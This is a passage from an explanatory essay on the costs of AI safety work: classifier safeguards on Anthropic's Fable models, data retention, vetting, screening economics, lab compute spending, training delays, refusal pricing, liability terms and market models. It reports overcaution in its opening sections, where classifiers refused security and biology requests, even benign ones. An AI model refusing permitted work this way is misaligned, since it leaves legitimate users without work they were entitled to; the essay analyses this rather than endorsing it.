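Security professionals complained about the safeguards soon after the June launch. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even requests to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. These are individual reports about Fable 5 and don't give an error rate, but Anthropic also acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter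 than ideal. It later said that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

The classifiers seem to cause most of this over-refusal. Anthropic found that the model itself very rarely refused harmless requests in the areas covered by its usage policy.

An average also doesn't show how unevenly fallbacks are spread across customers. If 5% of sessions involve a fallback, that could mean every customer gets one in every 20 sessions, or that 5% of customers get one in every session and the rest never do. Biology was closer to the second case. Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. In effect, it avoided a time-to-deployment tax by accepting more disruption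 after release, mostly for biologists.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules, retrained it, and reported that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so the update would have done little for the toxicologist. Anthropic said at the time that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

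### Logs and human review

The system may also keep a record of the exchange after answering the toxicologist. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required all requests to its most capable models, and the answers, to be stored for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The change affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing, since consumer conversations were already stored.

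By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each viewing is recorded in a log they can't alter. The toxicologist's employer might still object, since the questions could reveal an unpatented drug.

Banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected more strongly. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that firms in regulated industries had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules.

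In September Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. A business can keep the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring still checks for signs of serious misuse, but it sends any alerts to the customer's staff for review. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

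This reduces the loss of privacy by moving some of the work to the customer. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* notes that cloud providers will bill customers for storing and moving the data. The customer also needs people to read the alerts. A large bank already has these people, while a small company may have to hire someone or add the job to an engineer's duties.

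Safety also suffers, at least temporarily. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no stored records. For the customers who objected, Anthropic therefore has to do without monitoring that it had described as necessary.

### What vetting costs

The toxicologist's company could apply for access through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, and a security firm could use the equivalent programme for cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token as Fable 5.2, at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, so successful applicants pay no extra for usage, but they do have to complete an application and wait for a decision. Anthropic has to pay staff to examine the applications.

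Much of the burden so far has been that customers got access late or not at all. When Mythos 5 launched in June, only a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies could use it, with a few biology researchers to follow. In September IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to the life sciences industry, still described the biology programme as invite-only. By November Anthropic was inviting organisations to apply and said it had recently expanded both programmes.

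Vetting is a fixed cost, so it favours large users. If an application takes 20 hours of staff time, a drug company with 500 scientists on Mythos will hardly notice. A freelance security researcher who needs the model for two jobs a year might reasonably give up and use something else. Approved accounts still need monitoring, because some of the misuse Anthropic has found involved credentials stolen from business customers.

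### Concentrating the tax on risky actions

Fable and Mythos apply stricter safeguards to some subjects and looser ones to some customers. A more ambitious version of this idea would reserve very expensive safety measures for the few actions that could cause a catastrophe. It is meant to answer the common objection that any company paying for costly safety work will lose business to competitors who don't. The objection usually assumes that the company pays the extra cost on every action, and it is much weaker if only a few actions need the expensive measures.

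Most of what an AI agent does for a bank is routine, such as formatting a report or looking up an address, but a few actions, such as transferring money or deleting a backup, could do serious damage. The bank could have several models check each risky action independently, or use a slower model that has gone through far more testing. If a risky action then costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, and one action in 1,000 is risky, 999 actions cost one unit each and one costs 100. The total is 1,099 units instead of 1,000, an increase of only 9.9%.

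That sum assumes that the bank already knows which action is the dangerous one. In practice something has to screen all 1,000, and it will make mistakes. Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous, M the cost of the special treatment relative to an ordinary action, s the cost of screening each action, a the share of harmless actions that set off a false alarm, and m the share of dangerous ones that the screen misses. The extra cost is then

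s + [p(1 − m) + a(1 − p)] × (M − 1).

If screening costs 1% as much as an action, wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and misses no dangerous ones, the extra cost comes to about 110%. Screening accounts for 1 percentage point of this and the dangerous actions for 9.9, as before. The other 98.9 points come from harmless actions flagged by mistake. Harmless actions are so much more common that a 1% error rate produces ten false alarms for every real danger.

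| Screening cost | False-alarm rate | Extra cost from dangerous actions | Extra cost from false alarms | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.9% | 0 | 9.9% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 9.9% | 4.9% | 15.8% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 20.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.9% | 98.9% | 109.8% |

The tax stays small only if false alarms are about as rare as dangerous actions. Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05%, which suggests that this is possible for a narrow category such as weapons requests, though Fable's experience with cybersecurity and biology suggests that it is much harder for a broad one.

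The total cost falls when the screen misses dangerous actions, so it is a poor measure of whether the safeguards work. If the screen misses a tenth of the dangerous actions, the extra cost falls by about one percentage point, but for every million actions, 100 dangerous ones go ahead without the special treatment.

Screening in stages can recover much of the saving. Suppose every flagged action in the 1% case goes to a second check that costs as much as one ordinary action, clears 90% of the false alarms and lets no dangerous action through. The total extra cost then falls from 110% to about 22%. Cunningham and colleagues' probe escalates 5.5% of traffic. If that traffic skipped the second check and went straight to treatment costing 100 times as much as an ordinary action, the total bill would be more than six times the original.

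The first stage still has to use very little compute, because it runs on all traffic. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, a small classifier ran first and sent only about 10% of traffic to a larger one, yet the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the screening compute.

A company can also design its work so that dangerous actions are easy to identify, just as few firms let every employee make payments from the company bank account. If a bank allows only one agent to transfer money, and the others have to send it requests, the bank doesn't need a classifier to guess which actions are transfers. It can apply expensive safeguards only to that agent. This works for payments and backups, where software can control access. It doesn't help much with a chatbot, because toxicologists and poisoners type their questions into the same text box.

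Screening actions one at a time also works badly when no single action is dangerous, because it would pass every step of a harmful plan. Anthropic stores records for 30 days because some misuse is visible only in a pattern across many requests. To catch such misuse, the developer has to keep and compare records of ordinary actions too, which puts part of the cost back on every customer.

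## Staff, computing power and delay before release

A developer has a large bill to pay before it sells anything. The table lists the work that usually comes between pretraining and release.

| Work | What it involves | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data and human ratings | People write example answers and compare the model's own | Hours of paid work, whatever the model's size |
| Safety training | The model learns from those examples | Computing power, which grows with the model |
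| Dangerous-capability tests | Staff check whether the model could help with, say, a cyberattack | Experts to write the tests once, and computing power for every run |
| Red-teaming | Paid attackers try to make the model misbehave | Skilled labor, which grows with the range of things the model can do |
| Outside testing | Independent specialists do their own checks | Fees, and staff time to support them |
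| Documentation | Staff record the results and the case for release | Staff time, mostly fixed |
| Security | Engineers protect the weights from theft | Mostly fixed, but higher if the weights are worth more to a thief |

Documentation alone can be a big job. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 65 pages on the possibility that its models are misaligned in high-stakes settings, which is just one threat. Outside testing has also become more demanding. Anthropic now gives "employee-like access" to evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

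A developer must also monitor its models when its own staff use them. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. Only the 50 or so most urgent reach a human reviewer, so most of this cost is computing power.

### Leike's estimates from 2022

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike made a "pretty rough" guess that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it started from. Most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar amount of effort. Leike thought companies would in practice spend more on aligning larger models, because an expensive model justifies a bigger alignment team.

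The training sequence took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By late 2022 the company could produce "a pretty good model" in three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. But Leike's essay also suggests that the time may not keep falling. Once models do work that people struggle to judge, developers need new evaluation methods, and speeding up the old sequence doesn't provide them.

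### Why small developers pay a higher rate

Suppose a developer has fixed safety costs of F and other safety costs that grow in proportion to its budget, at a rate v. If the model would cost D to develop without any safety work, the development tax is

F/D + v.

If F is $10 million and v is 2%, a developer with a $1 billion project pays a tax of 3%, while one with a $20 million project pays 52% for the same tests, documents and security team.

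Official estimates for the European Union's AI Act show the same problem. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of compliance at roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4%. But a supporting study estimated that a firm without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The setup cost is more than the value of one such product, but between 2% and 4% of the combined value of 50. These estimates predate ChatGPT and concern uses such as screening job applicants, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of testing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

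A small developer can avoid much of the fixed cost by starting from a model that a larger company has already trained and tested. However, the developer's own changes can undo the safety work. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training made the model far more likely to give harmful answers. A developer that makes a change like this has to repeat at least some of the tests.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

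In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The same month, half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and that its leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for chips. The sources were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint supports their account.

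The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing roughly triples each year. If computing power grew at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI also did not make clear whether the team would get the full amount every year or have to spread it over four years.

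### What Anthropic spends

Anthropic published its own figure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power that the company used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers only one week at one company. The total also excludes the computing power that serves customers, so the 6% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 20%.

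Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months.

If each of the 100 people costs the company $1 million a year, the move redirects $100 million. That is about 0.25% of what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure, which You estimates at close to $40 billion a year. But their pay understates what Anthropic gives up, because the company also loses the progress they would have made on its next model.

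*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the company takes extra computing power for safety from customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time before each advance but makes customers wait longer for the better service that advance would bring.

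If customers' service would improve a lot once the period of rapid development ends, the company should take the computing power from customers, because cutting capability research would postpone that improvement and hurt them more. If the improvement would be small, the company should cut capability research as well.

In Gan's main scenario, taking computing power from customers early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. No tested rule that also cut capability research lowered the chance by more than one additional percentage point. The starting risks are assumptions, so the model is more useful for comparing customers and capability research as sources of computing power than for predicting how much that computing power would reduce the risk.

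### Deciding which work counts as safety

Anthropic calls its 6% figure conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing power for its safeguard classifiers, 凤凰网 reports. The company also points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure total effort. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is compatible with the 6%.

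An invented budget of $1 billion shows how much the definition matters.

| Item | Cost | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and other product work | $750 million | | |
| Human ratings and fine-tuning | $120 million | | counts |
| Protecting the weights from theft | $60 million | | counts |
| Reliability testing | $30 million | | counts |
| Dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming | $25 million | counts | counts |
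| Research on alignment and misuse | $15 million | counts | counts |
| **Safety total** | | **$40 million** | **$250 million** |
| **Tax on the remaining cost** | | **4%** | **33%** |

The narrow definition covers only what the developer would drop if it cared only about sales. It would still pay for human ratings, because customers prefer a model that follows instructions, and it would still guard the weights, because a thief could sell the same product. The broad definition covers everything that makes the model behave as people want or keeps it out of the wrong hands. Both definitions are reasonable. The percentage also depends on the denominator, since $250 million is a third of the other costs but a quarter of the whole budget.

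Leike's 5–20% uses a broad definition, since it counts training that was mostly meant to make InstructGPT helpful. Anthropic's 6% uses a narrow definition and counts only computing power. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show whether the development tax rose or fell between 2022 and 2026. A company could choose the broad definition to impress a regulator or the narrow one to reassure investors.

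### What Anthropic has told investors

In the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic describes safety partly as a business risk. The company warns that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also warns of "political backlash" over its position on AI safety (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, 2026).

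In its prospectus, Anthropic gives an example of restraint. It delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of the weights. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) had reported this from the first public version of the filing, on October 26.

Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing played down the company's willingness to "pay real costs for safety", and concluded that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* several steps Anthropic was taking alone. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. This may be the delay mentioned in the prospectus or an extension of it.

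Johnson says the six-week delay was to a model's release, but Rojas and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) report that it was to training. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing. It also plans to wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model for capability research. Amodei recommends that legislation require a wait of more than 60 days.

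These steps are evidence against Mowshowitz's reading, though they are fairly modest. Smaller research projects continue during the training delay, and Amodei expects these projects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

### The price of a delay

When a company delays a model, it postpones some of the extra revenue the model would have earned and loses the rest. A business that planned to rewrite its billing software with the new model may do so six weeks later and spend the same amount. But someone who would have used the model to answer email in December won't have that email to answer in January, so the company loses that revenue. The company may also lose customers to a rival that releases a similar model first.

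If the delay lasts d months, the new model would have added r in revenue each month, and a share p of that revenue is only postponed, the loss is

d × r × (1 − p) + L × t.

Here L is the monthly revenue from customers who leave for the rival, and t is the number of months they stay away after the delayed model comes out.

Suppose the new model would bring in an extra $400 million a month, and half of the money missed during a delay would still arrive later. Suppose also that for every six weeks of delay, a rival that releases its model first takes customers worth $40 million a month, who stay away for a year.

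| Delay | Revenue forgone at first | Only postponed | Lost to a rival | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, no rival | $600 million | $300 million | 0 | $300 million |
| Six weeks, rival ships first | $600 million | $300 million | $480 million | $780 million |
| Three months, no rival | $1,200 million | $600 million | 0 | $600 million |
| Three months, rival ships first | $1,200 million | $600 million | $960 million | $1,560 million |

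In this example the rival more than doubles the loss, which is why competition tempts companies to cut testing short. The result depends heavily on how long customers stay away. Leike noted that businesses which connect their software to a model can switch developers cheaply, so they may leave quickly when a rival has something better, but they can come back just as quickly.

The figures also treat all revenue as lost profit. A developer saves some computing power when it serves fewer customers, but it may already have paid for that power under a long-term contract.

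Anthropic's existing models stay on sale during its six-week delay, so six weeks of its total revenue would be the wrong measure of the delay's cost. That revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026, based on the total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026), and about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter, based on Mowshowitz's total.

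If all of the company's growth depends on new models and the whole schedule slips by six weeks, the delay would cost at most roughly $950 million a month for as long as the growth lasts. Revenue grew by 45% over the third quarter, or about 20% every six weeks, so running six weeks late would leave monthly revenue about 17% below the $5.6 billion it would otherwise be. The real cost is probably far lower, since sales also grow when existing customers find more uses for models they already have.

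Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Nobody can know how many of ChatGPT's users Claude would have won if it had been released first. Amodei has since written that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

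Whether a company can afford to wait also depends on its cash. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) recommends that before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue and what the company would still owe its customers. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could survive a 90-day delay despite its enormous computing contracts, but a start-up with three months of cash would run out of money by the end of the delay.

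## How the cost passes between developers and their customers

Developers can pass on the cost of safety work by charging deployers more. They can also shift the burden to deployers through refused requests, contracts that make deployers responsible for accidents, and safety work that deployers have to do themselves.

### Prices and refused requests

Anthropic doesn't list safety as a separate charge. In June 2026 it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, although only Fable had the safeguard classifiers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the base price stayed the same in September, when Fable 5.1 came out with new safeguards for businesses. It fell by 20% with Fable 5.2.

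This doesn't prove that Anthropic absorbs the cost, because it might have cut prices further without the safeguards. If screening adds only about 1% to computing costs, its effect on prices would be hard to detect alongside a 20% cut. But Fable's users don't pay extra for the classifiers or get a discount for the refusals.

Deployers can also pay for the refusals themselves. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if a classifier blocks a request before the answer starts, the deployer pays nothing for that attempt if the request was about cybersecurity, but pays for the input if it was about biology. If the classifier cuts off an answer partway, the deployer pays for the input and whatever the model had already written.

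The table applies these rules to a request with 10,000 input tokens and a full answer of 1,000 tokens. It uses Fable 5's launch prices. Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over blocked cybersecurity requests, costs half as much, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch.

| What happens | Deployer pays |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 answers | $0.15 |
| A classifier blocks a cybersecurity request at once, and Opus 4.8 answers | $0.075 |
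| A classifier blocks it halfway through the answer, and Opus 4.8 starts again | $0.20 |
| A classifier blocks a biology request at once, with no fallback set up | $0.10 |

In the third case, the deployer pays a third more than Fable's own answer would have cost and gets the answer from a weaker model. In the last case, the deployer pays ten cents and receives nothing in return.

Anthropic says it charges for blocked biology requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and because it measures few false positives in that category. But Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the safeguards as "intentionally broad" and says they catch a large fraction of biology questions that could be used for good or harm. A question from a toxicologist at a drug company may therefore count as a correct block, so a low false-positive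 rate doesn't mean that few legitimate customers pay for refusals.

Refusals also delay answers, because when Fable blocks a request before answering, the user waits through the failed attempt before seeing the first word. The attempt still counts toward the deployer's request limit. If the fallback model has reached its own limit, the user gets only the refusal, so a busy deployer needs spare capacity on both models.

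### Who pays when something goes wrong

Suppose a travel agency's chatbot wrongly tells customers that they can cancel their bookings for free. The agency's contract with the developer largely determines whether the agency or the developer pays. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement and its *Service terms* (2026). These are standard terms, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones.

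| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that answers are suitable | Customer's job, including deciding when a person should review them | Customer's job |
| Claims that the service or its answers infringe copyright or similar rights | Anthropic pays, with exceptions | OpenAI pays, with exceptions |
| Other claims the customer must cover for the developer | Those about the customer's inputs or its breach of usage rules | Those about the customer's own applications, its content or its breach of the agreement |
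| Cap on most other liability | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that answers will be accurate. If the agency paid $60,000 in fees over the past year and the bad advice costs it $2 million, the liability cap would normally limit its claim against the developer to $60,000. Both contracts also generally exclude lost profits. If the travelers sue OpenAI instead, the agency must cover OpenAI's costs, because the claim concerns the agency's application. Anthropic's wording is narrower, but a claim about a chatbot's answer could still involve the customer's inputs.

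OpenAI's promise to cover copyright claims doesn't apply if the customer disabled, ignored or didn't use a relevant safety feature. A customer that turns off a filter because it blocks too many legitimate requests therefore takes on a legal risk that OpenAI would otherwise carry.

Both contracts also let the developer suspend a customer that breaks the rules. Anthropic can do this if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users has broken them. It accepts no liability for the resulting losses, so the customer bears the cost of the interruption even if Anthropic was wrong. OpenAI's customers can terminate the agreement if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but they must decide within five business days of OpenAI's notice. This right might cover updates to safeguards.

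### Safety work left to the deployer

Deployers take on work as well as risk under these contracts. Anthropic's customers must warn their users to check factual claims. OpenAI's customers are responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, and must give clear instructions, set limits and review the agents' actions. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks changes to such terms, dates these duties to September 30, 2026.

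Checking answers can easily cost a deployer more than screening them costs the developer, and the developer's accounts would not include that expense. If a deployer buys 50,000 answers a month at $0.15 each, its bill is $7,500. Screening that adds 1% to the developer's costs would then add at most $75 a month. If the deployer's staff check 2% of the answers, spend three minutes on each and cost $40 an hour, checking costs $2,000 a month, or 27% of the bill.

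### Tsoy's model of the market

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much safety work each side would choose to do. One developer sells access to a model, and several deployers use it to make competing products. Everyone maximizes profit and anticipates what the others will do later. They act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
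2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over an access fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety data to add for its own product.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Tsoy assumes that accidents, such as the travel agency's bad advice, cost only the deployers, through damaged reputations or fines. Before the access fee, the cost of making one unit of a product is

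c = a + b/N^β.

Here N is the amount of safety data behind the product, and b is the extra cost at baseline safety (N = 1). The exponent β sets how quickly more data reduces this extra cost, and a is the cost that would remain with unlimited data. If a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the unit cost is 0.5 at N = 1, 0.4 at N = 4 and 0.35 at N = 16, so each further reduction takes much more data than the last.

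The total N combines the deployer's own data, k, with the developer's data, n:

N = k + n^ρ.

Because ρ is between 0 and 1, the developer's general data is less useful for a particular product than the deployer's own data. A travel agency, for example, learns more from its own customers' questions about cancellations than from the developer's general data. But the developer's data helps every deployer.

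### Two competing deployers

Suppose there are two deployers, and customers see their products as partial substitutes, with a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For each unit of market size, a deployer sells

q = (1.5 − 2 × own cost + 0.5 × rival's cost)/3.75

and earns q². Costs here include the access fee. Prices and costs are on a scale where nobody would pay more than 1.

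If both deployers have a unit cost of 0.5, each sells 0.2 and earns 0.040. The table shows what happens when one or both cut their unit cost to 0.4 by reducing accidents. The last two columns subtract 0.020 from the profit of any deployer that invests, as an example of what the safety work might cost.

| Who invests | A earns | B earns | A after paying | B after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
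| Only A | 0.064 | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

When A invests alone, it gains 0.024 and B loses 0.005, not counting the cost of the safety work. About a fifth of A's gain comes from B, because A can now sell more cheaply and take some of B's business.

That makes A willing to spend more than the improvement is worth to the two firms together. At a cost of 0.020, A is better off investing. B then invests too, because that leaves it with 0.038 instead of 0.035. Both end up with less than the 0.040 they started with. Tsoy finds more generally that competing deployers tend to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit.

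The deployers' customers benefit, however. When both firms cut their costs by 0.10, their prices fall from 0.70 to 0.64, so 60% of the saving reaches the customers. The customers gain 0.026 in total, while the two firms together lose 0.005. In Tsoy's model, competition can push spending beyond what is best for firms and customers combined, but only with eight or more deployers at this level of substitutability.

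The same equations show that deployers can pass on more of a safety surcharge when their competitors also pay it. If the developer raised both deployers' costs by 0.10, prices would rise by 0.06. If only one of the two paid the surcharge, it could raise its price by only about 0.047, because some customers would switch to its rival. With ten deployers all paying the surcharge, prices would rise by about 0.085.

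### Why the developer may do too little

The developer in Tsoy's model doesn't pay for accidents, but it still has a reason to prevent them because deployers will pay more for a safer model. The developer's share of the gain from safety depends on its bargaining power, and the deployers keep the rest.

Suppose safety data costs everyone $1,000 a batch and ρ is 0.5, so four batches from the developer replace two of a deployer's own. If eight deployers would otherwise collect at least four batches each, the developer's four batches cost $4,000 and save the deployers $16,000 in total. Sixteen batches would replace four of each deployer's own, so they would cost $16,000 and save $32,000.

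| Developer's batches | Cost | Deployers' savings | Joint gain | Developer's gain with a half share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4,000 | $16,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| 16 | $16,000 | $32,000 | $16,000 | 0 |

Collecting sixteen batches of data would be best for the industry, but a developer that gets half the savings does best by collecting four. The deployers would pay it to collect more, but they negotiate the fee after it has decided how much to collect, and bargaining still gives it only part of the extra savings.

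The finished products are equally safe in both cases, because the deployers make up the difference with their own data. As long as the deployers do some of the work themselves, the developer's underinvestment raises the cost of safety without making the products less safe. More data from the developer makes the products safer only once it exceeds the amount the deployers would have wanted anyway.

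Charging by the token further weakens the developer's incentive to invest, because a higher token price makes each deployer produce less. A flat subscription fee doesn't reduce output, so the developer in Tsoy's model earns and invests more with subscriptions.

### Standards and liability

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for finished products has no effect if the deployers already meet it. A stricter standard makes the products safer, and the developer doesn't cut its own investment in response. But the deployers have to buy more data than they otherwise would, which can reduce their profits so much that they stop using the developer's model.

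A standard for the developer can increase the industry's joint profit if it isn't too strict. In the example above, requiring 16 batches would raise the joint gain by $4,000. But the developer would lose its whole $4,000 gain, and a much stricter rule could drive it out of the market.

If a regulator shifts part of the existing accident costs from deployers to the developer, the access fee rises to compensate, and everyone's investment and profit stay the same. Adding new liability has a mixed effect, because it makes accidents more expensive but also leaves less profit to spend on preventing them.

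The contract terms described earlier hardly matter in Tsoy's model, but they probably matter more in practice, because most real customers pay a published price rather than a fee negotiated separately with the developer. If Anthropic took on liability for accidents and raised its price for everyone, careful deployers would help pay for accidents caused by careless ones. A developer in that position would also want some control over how deployers use its model. When the developer is liable in Tsoy's model, it bargains with the deployer over the deployer's safety work as well as the fee. OpenAI takes a small step toward such control by refusing to cover copyright claims against customers that disabled its safety features.

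Tsoy expects competition between developers to lower access fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety, but only if deployers find it hard to switch. If switching is easy, developers undercut one another until they can no longer recover their safety spending. This is a serious weakness in the argument because, as Leike noted, switching is often easy.

### When weak regulation backfires

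Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a very different conclusion about minimum standards. In the simplest version of their model, a developer makes a model safe to some level, and a single deployer then makes it safer. A safer product brings in more revenue, which the two share in proportions they agree on before either invests. Each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much.

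Suppose the developer and the deployer share the revenue equally, and revenue equals the final level of safety. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.50. A regulator then requires the deployer's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the firms were already achieving.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
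| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With the weak rule, the developer can stop investing in safety and still collect half the revenue, because the law makes the deployer do the safety work. The deployer still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that in their simple model, whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak rule aimed only at the deployer will backfire in this way.

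Stricter rules for both firms make the product safer and both firms richer. Each firm wanted the other to invest more but couldn't hold it to a promise to do so, and the rules solve that problem.

Tsoy's model has no backfiring effect, mainly because its deployers have a target for the finished product and make up any shortfall when the developer does less. A legal minimum below that target changes nothing, since deployers would meet it however little the developer did. In Laufer and colleagues' model, by contrast, an unregulated deployer adds 0.25 whatever it receives. The developer keeps investing because safety and revenue would fall to 0.25 if it did nothing, but the weak rule removes that risk.

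The models also differ in when the firms bargain. Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after collecting its safety data, so it gets less for a less safe AI model. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a developer that does no safety work still receives the share agreed beforehand. The deployers in that model also don't compete, so none invests to win a rival's customers.

Which model fits better probably depends on the kind of safety work. A travel agency can keep adding test questions until its chatbot rarely gives bad advice about cancellations, much as Tsoy assumes. But if the developer never trained the AI model to resist people trying to trick it, a deployer that can't change the weights may struggle to make up for that, however much it spends. A weak rule that applies only to deployers is riskier in the second case.

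### Harm to people outside the deal

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that cost the deployer money and excludes catastrophes. When a travel agency's chatbot gives bad advice, the agency loses customers or pays compensation, so it will pay the developer for a safer model. But if an AI system helps someone release a dangerous virus, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer or the deployer.

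Suppose a deployer's product has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that would cost outsiders $10 billion. Preventing it is worth $1 million a year to society. But if the deployer's whole business is worth $50 million, that is the most it can lose, so a deployer interested only in profit would pay the developer at most $5,000 a year to remove the risk. The developer's contract with the deployer also gives it little protection, because the victims never agreed to the contract's cap on liability, and a promise from the deployer to cover the developer's losses is worth at most $50 million.

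Firms may not pay even for harm to a deployer's own customers. In an appendix, Tsoy adds harm that costs the firms nothing in fines or lost sales. This usually raises the amount of safety work that would be best for everyone, but not the amount the firms choose. The exception is when more safety data would do little to reduce this harm. Extra safety work could then make things worse, because it cuts the firms' other accident costs, which leads them to sell more and cause more of the harm that remains.

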